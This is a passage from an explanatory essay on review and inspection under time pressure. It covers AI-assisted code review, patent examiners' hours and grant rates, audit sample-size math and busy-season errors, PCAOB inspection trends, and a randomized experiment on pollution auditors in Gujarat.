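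The likely reason is that quick feedback makes submitting code more attractive. Human contributors sent in more pull requests in the first month, then fewer than in the comparison group, while pull requests from automated accounts kept rising. Maintainers may also have started using the AI reviewer just as their projects were getting busier, which would exaggerate its effect.

Pull requests from people merged slightly faster with the AI, but the advantage shrank as the pull requests got larger. Pull requests from automated accounts merged more slowly. Xu and colleagues measured only how quickly changes merged, not how many errors they contained.

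Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 people at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Of those who answered, 78% thought AI had made their reviews better, and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, probably because people with long queues are more likely to look for help. Overall, 56% said that keeping up had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22% said it had become easier. Only about 9% of those invited took part, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

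Reviewers also have to do work that authors used to do. Almost half the developers said they now more often meet authors who can't explain or justify their own changes, while 26% said this happens less often. One described trying to coach an author's AI through the comments, with the author relaying messages. Supervising an agent while it works is a different job from reviewing code, and the author could have done it before asking for a review.

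Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, call missing explanations, tests and ownership "reviewability debt". The 239 practitioners they surveyed wanted a limited change, a reason for it, evidence that it worked, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. They did not reject AI-written changes on principle. Some projects have turned such expectations into rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement.

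Such rules can save labor as well as move it. An author who already understands a change may explain it in ten minutes, while a reviewer without that explanation may need an hour to work it out. If the author doesn't understand it either, explaining it takes an hour too, but at least the person who chose to submit the code does the work.

### Security flaws waiting for a fix

AI can also search existing code for errors, but people then have to check what it reports, and false alarms can make that impractical. Xu and colleagues recount that in January 2026 the project behind cURL, a tool for transferring data over the internet, stopped paying for reports of security flaws. A surge of poor AI-generated reports had taken up much of its maintainers' time and produced few usable findings.

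Real flaws also create a queue, because someone must repair the code without breaking anything else and then review the repair. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had gone to maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed. Some reports may have been recent, and maintainers may have repaired some flaws without anyone updating the ledger. But if each of the 4,866 takes four hours to confirm, repair and review, clearing the queue would take about 19,500 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work for one person.

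## Patent examination: the effect of less time per case

Patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves up to 20 years of legal protection from competitors. They have far more time per item than moderators or radiologists. The US patent office sets that time in advance and cuts it at each promotion, so researchers can see what happens when the same examiner has less time for the same kind of work.

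### Approval by default

A patent application describes an invention and lists claims, which define what the patent would cover. A supervisor assigns the application, usually at random, to an examiner in a group of eight to fifteen who specialize in the invention's field. The examiner searches for prior art, meaning earlier patents and other publications, and compares it with the claims.

An invention lacks novelty if a single earlier document covers it. It is obvious if a person skilled in the field could easily have arrived at it from what was already known. Obviousness takes the most time to establish because an examiner usually has to find several documents and explain why someone would have combined them. The examiner then writes to the applicant, who can amend the claims or argue back. Including these exchanges, an examination takes about 19 hours on average.

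The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who can't state a reason for rejecting it must grant the patent. This applies equally to an examiner who runs out of time before finding the crucial document and to one who searches thoroughly and finds nothing. A shortage of time therefore tends to produce missed errors rather than false alarms.

Other rules also favor granting applications. Lemley (2001) points out in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* that examiners have to write down their reasons for rejecting an application but not for allowing it, so a grant can reveal as little about how the application was checked as a code approval without comments. Applicants can also refile after a "final" rejection, so only a grant is sure to close the case.

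### The same examiner with fewer hours

Each promotion cuts an examiner's hours per application by 10 to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts to test whether time pressure leads examiners to approve too much. Their data, which a 2014 working paper describes in detail, cover 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 examiners. In simplified form, their model is

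grantₐ = αᵢ + γₜ + β(gradeᵢₜ) + δ(experienceᵢₜ) + εₐ

Here grantₐ is 1 if examiner i grants application a in year t, and 0 otherwise. The term αᵢ is the examiner's usual tendency to grant, and γₜ is the effect of anything common to all examiners that year. The coefficient β is the effect of the pay grade compared with the lowest grade in the study, δ is the effect of years of experience, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

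| Pay grade | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Hours per application, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Rise with experience estimated separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 6.4 points | 1.6 points |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 10.2 points | 3.2 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |
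| GS-13, partial signing authority | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.1 points | 7.7 points |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 19.0 points | 10.8 points |

Examiners granted 68% of the applications in the sample, so even the smaller estimate is a large effect. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 points if every examiner had as many hours as those at GS-7. That would mean 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year.

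Examiners also searched less and made fewer of the most laborious objections, such as obviousness. Between GS-7 and GS-14, the share of their rejections based on obviousness fell by 4.4 percentage points, compared with a sample average of 45%. The share of a patent's cited prior art that came from the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 4 points, compared with an average of 55%. This second share is a rough measure of searching, partly because it covers only applications that became patents.

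### Time, experience or status

An earlier study by Lemley and Bhaven Sampat found that experienced examiners grant more patents, but it mostly compared different people. The pattern may have arisen because strict examiners quit or lenient ones do better at the patent office. Following each examiner through several promotions controls for differences between examiners that stay fixed over a career. Random assignment of applications makes it unlikely that senior examiners receive better ones.

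Experience is harder to separate from promotion, because most examiners spend less than a year at each of the lower grades. They stay longer at the higher grades, where the grant rate jumps on promotion and later drifts down. By the ninth year at GS-14, it is about 7 percentage points below its first-year level. If experience alone made examiners more lenient, the rate should keep rising between promotions.

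Promotion can also give examiners more authority. At GS-13, they can earn the right to sign their own first decisions, and at GS-14 they can sign everything. Less supervision might make them careless. Frakes and Wasserman reply that the grant rate also rises at earlier promotions, which bring no new authority, and that obviousness rejections fall more consistently than rejections that take less time. But supervisors may informally relax their checks at each promotion, and careless examiners would probably cut corners on the most tedious work first.

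The study's evidence that the extra patents are of below-average quality comes mainly from renewals. Owners must pay fees to keep a patent in force, and they were 42 percentage points less likely to renew one for an eighth year if the examiner had been at GS-14 rather than GS-7. The extra patents alone can't explain a drop that large. If the grant rate rises from about 54% to 73%, the extra patents make up 26% of the total, so the renewal rate could fall by at most 26 points even if owners abandoned every one of them. Either the other patents also became less valuable or the estimate is too high. Renewal also measures commercial value, which an invention can lack even if it is new.

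### A better test of validity: drug patents

*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) compares US decisions on drug patents with those of the European Patent Office, which applies similar standards but spends more on each application and uses teams of examiners. If the European office rejects an invention that the US office has approved, the US patent is more likely to be invalid, although European examiners make mistakes too.

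The study focuses on secondary patents, which cover features such as a drug's dosage or whether it comes as a capsule. Companies usually file them after the patent on the active ingredient, so they expire later and can keep cheaper generic versions off the market.

The share of an examiner's secondary patents that also won approval in Europe was 9.7 percentage points lower in the year after a promotion than in the year before. For patents on active ingredients, the drop was only 2.3 points and could have been due to chance. This difference fits the explanation that examiners had less time per case, because they can search for a chemical structure fairly quickly but need longer to judge whether a new capsule is obvious.

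European approval was steady before promotion, dropped immediately afterwards, and rose slowly over the following year. GS-11 and GS-14 examiners, who are three promotions apart, also differed by only about 10 points. Part of each drop therefore seems to be temporary, either because examiners adapt to having less time or because they ease off after they are promoted. In a short summary of their earlier study, Frakes and Wasserman suggest making the cuts smaller or phasing them in over a year.

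In February 2010, the office gave every examiner two more hours per application. European approval of secondary patents then rose, but there was no similar change for patents on active ingredients. This is probably the best evidence that time itself matters, since the extra hours didn't come with promotions.

Frakes and Wasserman then estimate what would happen if examiners had 50% more time for the roughly 23,400 secondary drug applications filed each year. The extra hours would cost about $20 million, or $850 per application. Patents would go to court 195 fewer times, which would save $32.2 million. The 95% confidence interval for the savings runs from $4.3 million to $46.5 million, so savings in legal costs alone might not justify the reform.

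Earlier competition would be worth much more to patients. After allowing for patents that litigation would have removed anyway, generics would arrive 51.8 days sooner for the average drug. Across the 119 new drugs each year, that adds up to 16.9 years of earlier competition, worth $3.9 billion to consumers in today's money. Nearly all of this is money that drug companies would otherwise have received, and the gain from people using more of the drugs is only about $90 million.

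Lower profits might also discourage research. The change could mean 0.15 to 1.1 fewer new drugs a year, depending on which earlier study is right about how strongly companies respond. At the upper end, the consumer gain would disappear if each lost drug were worth $3.5 billion to society after research costs. Without the transfer from companies to patients, the net gain is about $102 million, which would disappear if each lost drug were worth only $93 million. Frakes and Wasserman do not settle on a value for the lost drugs.

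### Lemley's case for checking later

Lemley argues that the patent office is right not to examine applications too closely, because most patents never matter. Owners let nearly two-thirds lapse early by not paying the fees. Many of the rest serve to impress investors or discourage lawsuits from rivals, and some please the inventor. At most 2% of patents end up in a lawsuit, and fewer than 0.2% reach trial. He estimates that only about 5% are litigated or licensed for royalties.

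An examiner has to check applications without knowing which will be important. By the time a patent reaches court, the parties know that it matters, so their lawyers and technical experts spend hundreds or even thousands of hours on its validity. They may find sales or uses of the invention that don't appear in any database an examiner could search. Courts often disagreed with the patent office, striking down 46% of the patents on which they reached a final judgment about validity.

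Lemley's calculation starts with 275,000 applications a year and an average examination of 18 hours. He assumes that doubling those hours would raise an applicant's costs by half and reduce the number of patents by 10%. The total cost of obtaining patents would rise by $1.52 billion, while savings would be a tenth of the $2.62 billion spent on lawsuits and licensing, or $262 million. Even if the extra time caught every patent that a court would have struck down, the savings would reach only $1.21 billion. For the same money, society could add over a thousand hours of scrutiny to each patent in dispute.

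He also considers patent owners who demand a fee just low enough that paying it is cheaper than going to court. More thorough examination might prevent up to $443 million of these payments a year. Adding that to the original savings gives $705 million, still less than half the cost.

### The reply, and what it depends on

Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, repeated Lemley's calculation, replacing his guesses with estimates. The next table compares his figures with those in Frakes and Wasserman (2018), their summary of the article. The amounts are annual and come from different decades.

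| Effect of doubling examination time | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Office staff | included in the next row | $660 million more |
| Applicants' costs | $1.52 billion more | $301 million less |
| Lawsuits, challenges and licensing | $262 million less | $603 million less |
| Net result | $1.26 billion loss | $244 million gain |

Much of the disagreement concerns applicants' costs. Lemley expects careful examiners to raise more objections, which lawyers have to answer. Frakes and Wasserman expect fewer rounds of argument, because hurried examiners write weak rejections that applicants dispute. A review of their article on the legal scholarship website Jotwell gives their estimate as 0.56 fewer official letters per application. Without that saving, their reform would lose $57 million a year, unless it also reduced harms that neither calculation includes.

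Jotwell also reports that doubling the hours would prevent about 80,000 patents a year but only 2,400 court cases. That works out to $8,250 per patent prevented and $275,000 per court case avoided. Even on Frakes and Wasserman's figures, at least 97 of every 100 patents that the extra work would keep out would never have reached court, which is much of Lemley's point.

Finding enough examiners may also be hard. *Intellectual Property* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts 8,944 examiners in 2024. Nearly 50 examiners told GAO in focus groups that they put output ahead of quality. According to the US Patent and Trademark Office, 837,928 applications were still waiting for a first look in January 2025. At 19 hours each, that is roughly a year's work for the entire staff, and doubling the hours per application without hiring would make the queue grow much faster.

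Lemley's argument holds only if the errors that matter come to light later and someone can then undo the damage. Bad patents often meet the first condition, because an owner who wants money from a competitor has to come forward. But Lemley concedes that small companies sometimes drop a product instead of contesting the patent. Someone must also be willing to pay for a challenge. IPBiz's *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004) quotes Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges, who found that patent owners often have much more at stake than their challengers. A company that gets a patent struck down pays its own legal bill, even though its rivals benefit too.

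Courts undo the damage slowly and only in part. In litigated cases, the final ruling on validity came an average of 8.6 years after the patent was issued. Lemley accepts that this delay is harmful, but replies that stricter examination would also delay every good application. The drug study measures most directly how much the courts repair. Removing the doubtful secondary patents would bring forward the expiry of a drug's last patent by an average of 162 days. Litigation would have achieved 68% of that anyway, though patients don't get back what they paid in the meantime. The remaining third persists partly because companies settle many challenges, often on terms that keep generics out.

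The case for checking late also weakens if late challenges become harder to bring. A 2011 law created a board within the patent office where third parties can contest granted patents. IPWatchdog's *Stewart Says USPTO Wants Early Validity Challenges, Not Late IPRs* (2025) reports that Coke Stewart, then the office's acting director, wanted challengers to send prior art to examiners during examination instead of waiting to go to the board. This would give examiners better evidence without a long search of their own, but competitors rarely know that early which applications will matter to them.

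A company deciding how much AI-written code to check before release faces the same choice. It can reasonably rely on someone noticing and correcting a wrong total in an internal report after release. Waiting is much riskier for a flaw that exposes customers' records, because an attacker may find it first and nobody can make the records private again.

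## Financial audits: sampling, workload and pay

An auditor can check only a small share of a large company's transactions, whereas a patent examiner reads every application. In a financial audit, the company chooses and pays an outside accounting firm to give an opinion on whether its accounts are free of material misstatements, meaning errors or frauds large enough to influence investors. Heo, Kwon and Tan (2021) report in *Auditors’ Responses to Workload Imbalance and the Impact on Audit Quality* that PwC's 2014 audit of Samsung Electronics took 110 auditors a total of 43,411 hours. At one minute per transaction, the auditors could have checked about 2.6 million transactions in that time, probably a small part of what a company that size records in a year.

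Auditors therefore test samples. They combine the results with other evidence, including tests of the company's own controls, such as a rule that a second employee must approve any large payment.

### The audit risk model

Auditors decide how much to test by working backward from the risk they are willing to take:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves accounts that contain a material misstatement. Inherent risk is the chance that such a misstatement would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls would fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests would miss it. Auditors cannot change a company's inherent risk or control risk, but they can lower detection risk by testing more.

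Suppose an auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and estimates inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. The accounts then have a 40% chance of being materially wrong before the audit starts, so detection risk can be at most 0.05/0.40, or 12.5%. If the controls turn out to be useless, control risk rises to 100% and detection risk must fall to 6.25%.

Detection risk is broader than a reviewer's miss rate, which covers only the wrong items that the reviewer looks at. An auditor may also fail to find a misstatement because the sample didn't include it.

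The percentages are judgments, and multiplying them can understate the overall risk. An auditor may put control risk at 10% because the controls catch nine clerical errors in ten. But a chief executive who wants to inflate sales can order staff to bypass the controls, so control risk for that kind of misstatement may be close to 100%.

### How large a sample must be

If a share p of a company's invoices is wrong, the chance that one invoice picked at random is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who wants to rule out an error rate of p or more with 95% confidence needs a sample large enough that, at that error rate, it would come up clean no more than 5% of the time:

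(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299. If all 299 invoices are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the company's invoices are wrong. Ruling out an error rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 invoices. The required sample is roughly 3/p, where p is the error rate, so a standard ten times as strict needs about ten times as many checks. The total number of invoices hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a company with ten million invoices needs about the same sample as one with ten thousand.

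The formula assumes that the reviewer recognizes every wrong item. If the reviewer catches only a share d of them, the chance that a random item is wrong and the reviewer notices is p · d, which replaces p:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p · d)

At a 70% detection rate, the required sample rises from 299 items to 427. The next table assumes that each check takes six minutes and costs $5, as in the earlier example of 10,000 items.

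| Error rate to rule out | Items, perfect reviewer | Items, 70% detection rate | Cost at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 | $425 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | $2,135 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 | $21,395 |

A company that doesn't know its detection rate can easily overestimate what a clean sample proves. If the true detection rate is 50%, 427 clean items rule out error rates of 1.4% or more, rather than 1% or more. The company must also draw the items at random from the whole set, because 427 invoices from one branch reveal little about the other branches.

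A zero-error test also often rejects work that is within the limit. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, a perfect reviewer will find at least one error in 299 items 78% of the time. Planning to tolerate one error raises the sample needed for a 1% limit from 299 items to 473.

Auditors can put the allowed detection risk into the formula in place of 0.05. With the 1% limit and a perfect reviewer, a detection risk of 12.5% requires 207 items, and 6.25% requires 276. An auditor who wrongly trusts the company's controls will therefore test too few items. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, describes a case in *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026). Deloitte had not tested any controls over the prices that a consumer staples company used to record some of its revenue, but it chose a sample size that depended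 on those controls working. Inspectors found the sample too small.

### What a clean sample can hide

Auditors can estimate the error rate cheaply from a sample, but they catch few of the errors that way. If 10,000 items contain 100 errors, a reviewer who checks 427 items and detects 70% of the errors in them will find about three and leave about 97. The sample is still useful if it leads the company to fix the cause of the errors or pay for checking the rest.

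Random samples are weakest when a single item can cause most of the loss. Suppose 10,000 invoices total $20 million, and one of them is a fake for $1 million. A random sample of 299 invoices has a 3% chance of including it. The other 97% of the time, the auditor may correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of the invoices are wrong and still miss a fake worth 5% of the total.

Auditors avoid this problem by sampling dollars instead of invoices. They keep a running total of the invoice amounts and examine the invoice that contains every 66,890th dollar, which again gives 299 selections. Any invoice larger than that interval is certain to be selected, including the $1 million fake. A fake invoice for $2,000, the average amount, still has only a 3% chance. The method also can't find a debt that the company left off its books, because a missing bill has no dollars to select. To find such debts,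 auditors look at payments made after the end of the year.

They also test more heavily where they expect trouble. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 items are high-risk and contain half of the 100 errors. A reviewer who checks 600 items at random and detects 70% of the errors in them will catch about four. The same reviewer will catch about 35 by checking all 500 high-risk items and 100 of the others. But errors then turn up in 6% of the checked items when the true error rate is 1%, so the auditor has to estimate each group's rate separately. The low-risk sample is too small for this, because finding no errors in those 100 items would rule out only an error rate above about 4%.

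Code changes have no dollar value to guide the sampling, and a one-line change to a login page can do more harm than a thousand new lines elsewhere. A software company therefore has to rely on its judgment of risk, which is another reason to keep checking at random some of the changes it considers low-risk.

### Long weeks in the busy season

More than 65% of listed US companies end their financial year in December, and in Korea more than 90% do. Much of the audit work therefore falls in the first three months of the next year.

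López and Peters (2012) compared US companies whose financial year ends in December with other companies, using 8,384 firm-years (one company in one year) from 2006 to 2009. The December companies had larger abnormal accruals, which are unusual amounts of income or expense recorded before or after the cash changes hands. They were also more likely to meet or beat certain earnings benchmarks. Both can be signs that managers adjusted profits and the auditor allowed it, although neither proves that the accounts were wrong. The pattern was stronger for companies whose auditor had more clients with the same year-end.

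The year-end is a rough measure of workload, since an audit firm can spread its December clients over several months. Korean law requires audit firms to disclose their fieldwork dates and the hours worked by each rank of auditor, which allows a more precise measure. Heo and colleagues used these records for 1,016 audits of the 2014 financial year. They defined a firm's busy season as the period when more than 20% of its clients had auditors doing year-end fieldwork at the same time, typically about three weeks.

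| | Busy season | Other times |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 671 | 345 |
| Accounts with errors corrected later | 14.8% | 10.1% |
| Days of fieldwork | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Auditor hours after year-end | 484 | 510 |
| Hours from senior auditors | 305 | 329 |

The researchers estimate from these hours that senior auditors, including managers, worked 12.4 hours a day during busy-season fieldwork. The estimate may be somewhat high because the calculation assigns all of their year-end hours to the fieldwork days.

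After adjusting for differences between clients, Heo and colleagues still found more misstatements in busy-season audits, and significantly fewer hours from senior auditors. Audits suffered less when senior and junior auditors did a larger share of the year-end work, but extra involvement by partners didn't help. This is plausible, because a partner reviewing the file can't easily make up for evidence that nobody collected. Doing more of the work before year-end also helped, but audit firms did no more of this early work for busy-season clients than for others.

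The busy-season effect disappeared when the researchers counted only material errors. There were 91 of those, compared with 134 errors of any size, so a real difference would have been harder to detect. Tired auditors may also let small errors through while still catching the large ones. Or some managers may have described material errors as immaterial to avoid an embarrassing correction.

*Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction* (Persellin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) reports a late 2013 survey of accounting graduates from three universities. The survey received usable answers from 776 current and former auditors, most of them from the four largest firms. The average respondent worked 65 hours a week in the busy season and 80 at its peak, but thought audit quality began to fall above 60, though 29% thought hours made no difference to quality.

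In one written answer, a senior manager's team issued a report even though staff had basically not done one of the most critical sections. In another, an auditor had trouble getting documents for the items in a sample, so the team drew a new random sample in the hope that its documents would arrive faster.

Replacing sampled items that lack documents can undermine the calculation. If 1% of items are wrong and half of the wrong ones lack documents, replacing every undocumented item halves the error rate in the sample. The chance of finding no errors in 299 items then rises from 5% to about 22%. The auditor's working papers will still show a random sample of the right size.

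These are auditors' opinions rather than error counts, and people who resent their hours may be more inclined to blame them for poor work. Persellin and colleagues also cite a 2010 study in which Agoglia and colleagues found that auditors under workload pressure still tended to choose face-to-face reviews over electronic ones when the risk of misstatement was high. This fits the Korean result for material errors, since it suggests that busy auditors prioritize the most important checks.

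The main evidence against a workload effect comes from companies that changed their year-end. Pacheco Paredes and Wheatley (2019), in *The effect of changing fiscal year-ends on audit fees and audit quality*, found no difference in audit quality after such a change. When companies moved to a less busy time, both audit fees and audit effort fell. Comparing companies before and after the change removes lasting differences between them. For example, a company with a December year-end may have more complicated accounts than one with a June year-end. Such differences could distort the comparisons by López and Peters and by Heo and colleagues.

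Still, companies choose when to change their year-end, and may do so during a merger or another upheaval that affects the accounts. The auditors also spent less effort after a move to a quieter time, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if they spread the same hours over shorter weeks. The busy season probably leads auditors to miss more small errors, but the evidence that they miss more large ones is weak.

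### Salaries and restatements

Audit offices that pay their staff less have a larger share of clients that later restate their accounts (publish corrected versions). Hoopes and colleagues (2018), in *Audit Personnel Salaries And Audit Quality*, found this pattern in Big Four offices (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) between 2004 and 2013, using US Department of Labor data on the salaries of individual associates, seniors and managers. Audit quality was also lower where audit staff earned less relative to staff in their firm's other lines of work.

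Higher pay may attract better auditors or keep experienced ones from leaving. But the auditors' salaries were not randomly assigned, unlike the online proofreaders' bonuses. An office in a rich city may pay more and also have clients with better accounting departments. Better-paying offices also charged higher fees, which could have paid for more hours on each audit. Restatements could even lead to lower pay, if an office with a record of them loses its best clients and can no longer afford good salaries.

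Young Hoon Kim, Matthew Ege and Dechun Wang studied the question using changes in the job market. According to a George Mason University summary, they counted job advertisements for people with public accounting experience in US cities during the first quarter of each year from 2010 to 2019. The number varied a lot. In New York, it fell by 30.4% between 2017 and 2018, then rose by 48.6% the next year. An increase of one standard deviation in advertisements made a restatement 3.6–4.3% more likely. If that is a relative increase, it would raise a restatement rate of 5% to only about 5.2%.

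Kim attributes the association to auditors leaving or being distracted by the thought of leaving. It was stronger in offices with heavier workloads and weaker among auditors who had received larger-than-average raises the year before. This pattern makes it more plausible that pay matters, but a booming local economy could produce both more accounting jobs and more complicated accounts. Firms may also give the largest raises to their best auditors.

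Even if higher pay prevents restatements, it may be expensive. The average Korean audit took 1,491 hours, so paying $10 an hour more would cost about $14,900 per audit. If the raise lowered the chance of a restatement by one percentage point, each restatement avoided would cost about $1.5 million. Both the raise and its effect are assumptions, but the calculation shows why a correlation is not enough to set a salary budget.

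### Inspecting the auditors

Congress created the PCAOB after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its inspectors review parts of selected audits and report the most serious deficiencies, cases where they believe the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence. The accounts may still be correct. The inspections of the three deficient Deloitte audits from 2025 did not lead any of the companies to restate their accounts or Deloitte to change any of its opinions.

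Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

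The share of inspected audits found deficient depends on the quality of both the audits and the inspections. If inspectors always catch 80% of deficient audits, a drop in findings from 26% to 8% means the true share fell from 32.5% to 10%. But the same drop would occur if the true share stayed at 32.5% and inspectors went from catching 80% of deficient audits to about 25%.

EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, also interprets the lower rates as meaningful progress. The decline began with the 2024 inspections. When the PCAOB published those results in March 2025, it credited its own efforts to make firms improve. BDO and Grant Thornton, which are much smaller than the Big Four, also improved in both years, so unless they improved for other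 reasons, the PCAOB can't have relaxed its standards only for the largest firms.

George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, argues that weaker inspection may explain part of the drop. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the rate would have been 14% or 17% in 2025, instead of 8%, if the earlier trend had continued. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. Firms can challenge draft findings, and Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of them. He notes that the board dated the four reports from May 21 to July 22, 2026, whereas all four of the previous year's reports had the same date. He admits that his suspicion is speculative, but considers it even more speculative to credit the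 whole drop to better audits.

The SEC had signaled that it wanted lighter inspections. King & Spalding's *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026), a law firm's advice to auditors, quotes the SEC's chief accountant saying that a fresh look at inspections could "serve to avoid unnecessary inspection findings." That might mean dropping trivial findings or inconvenient ones.

Budget cuts are a less convincing explanation for the 2025 results. In December 2025 the board set a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% below the 2025 budget, and planned to reduce its staff from 864 to 817, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*. But the inspections took place during 2025, when the budget was higher than in 2024. Spending in 2025 was about 6% under budget, but Soyoung Ho (2025), in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*, quotes a board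 member who said that the PCAOB had underspent by more than 7% on average since 2018. Inspectors also reviewed 256 Big Four audits in 2025, one more than in 2024.

The timing is also partial evidence against political interference. In September 2025, the PCAOB's acting chair announced that early results showed fewer serious deficiencies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025). The new chairman took office the following February, so at least some of the decline came before the new board. However, it is unclear from the early announcement how much did, and the final reports came out under the new leadership.

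Kramer calculates that a fall as large as the one from 20% to 8% would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. This makes luck an unlikely explanation only if the inspectors chose similar audits in both years. The PCAOB warns that its selections are not a representative sample and that the mix changes from year to year. Of the 64 Deloitte audits in 2025, inspectors chose 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a team looking at emerging problems chose the other four.

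All three deficient audits were among the 48 chosen for risk. By the sample-size formula, the 12 clean random audits rule out only a deficiency rate of about 22% or more in Deloitte's other work, even if inspectors miss nothing. In 2023 inspectors found serious deficiencies at the same rate, 21%, in the Deloitte audits they had chosen for risk (nine of 42) and in the others (three of 14).

Audits probably improved, and some of the last drop in deficiencies probably came from changes in inspection, but the published figures can't show how much. The PCAOB could find out by giving its current inspectors some audit files from 2023, without the original findings, and seeing whether they identify the same deficiencies. The old files would work like planted errors. If inspectors now found serious problems in far fewer of them, the standard of inspection would have changed.

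The PCAOB may soon have less to spend on such tests. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports a 2027 budget of $350 million, which still needs the SEC's approval. Inspection is already expensive. In 2025 the regulator reviewed parts of more than 880 audits, a board member said in the speech *Confidence in the Capital Markets*. Dividing that year's estimated spending of $376 million by 880 gives about $427,000 per audit, though the total also covers writing standards and punishing violations.

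The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control, meaning how it trains, supervises and checks its own auditors. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, he argues that a limited, non-statistical sample of audits reveals too little about how that system works. Inspectors would still open individual files, but mainly to see whether the system operates as the firm intends. This could uncover a cause that affects hundreds of audits, such as poor training in auditing revenue. The board member who gave the speech supports more attention to quality control, but hesitates to abandon the current way of choosing and reviewing audits because it may have driven most of the improvement. The change would also make it much harder to compare later deficiency rates with those of 2023 to 2025.

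## Environmental and food-safety inspections: who pays, and when the visit falls

A company that dislikes its financial auditor's opinion can hire another firm the next year, which gives auditors a reason to keep their clients happy. Polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also hired their own auditors, until an experiment in which some factories no longer chose or paid them.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

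Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit an audit every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict, since no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

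Audit prices were too low for many auditors to have been taking all the measurements. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers had engineering colleges measure the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that only 41% were. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at 75–100% of it, compared with 19% in the colleges' rechecks. They also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges found. An auditor who doesn't measure anything can write down a figure slightly under the limit whether the plant is dirty or clean.

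The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random half got a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900).
- The colleges rechecked a random 20% of readings without warning, typically ten days after the audit visit.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

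For the bonus, the researchers scored each reading as

δ = (auditor's reading − recheck) / standard deviation of the rechecks

and averaged the scores across pollutants, giving air and water equal weight. Random measurement errors tend to cancel out in such an average, but a habit of reporting low figures does not.

| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
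| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
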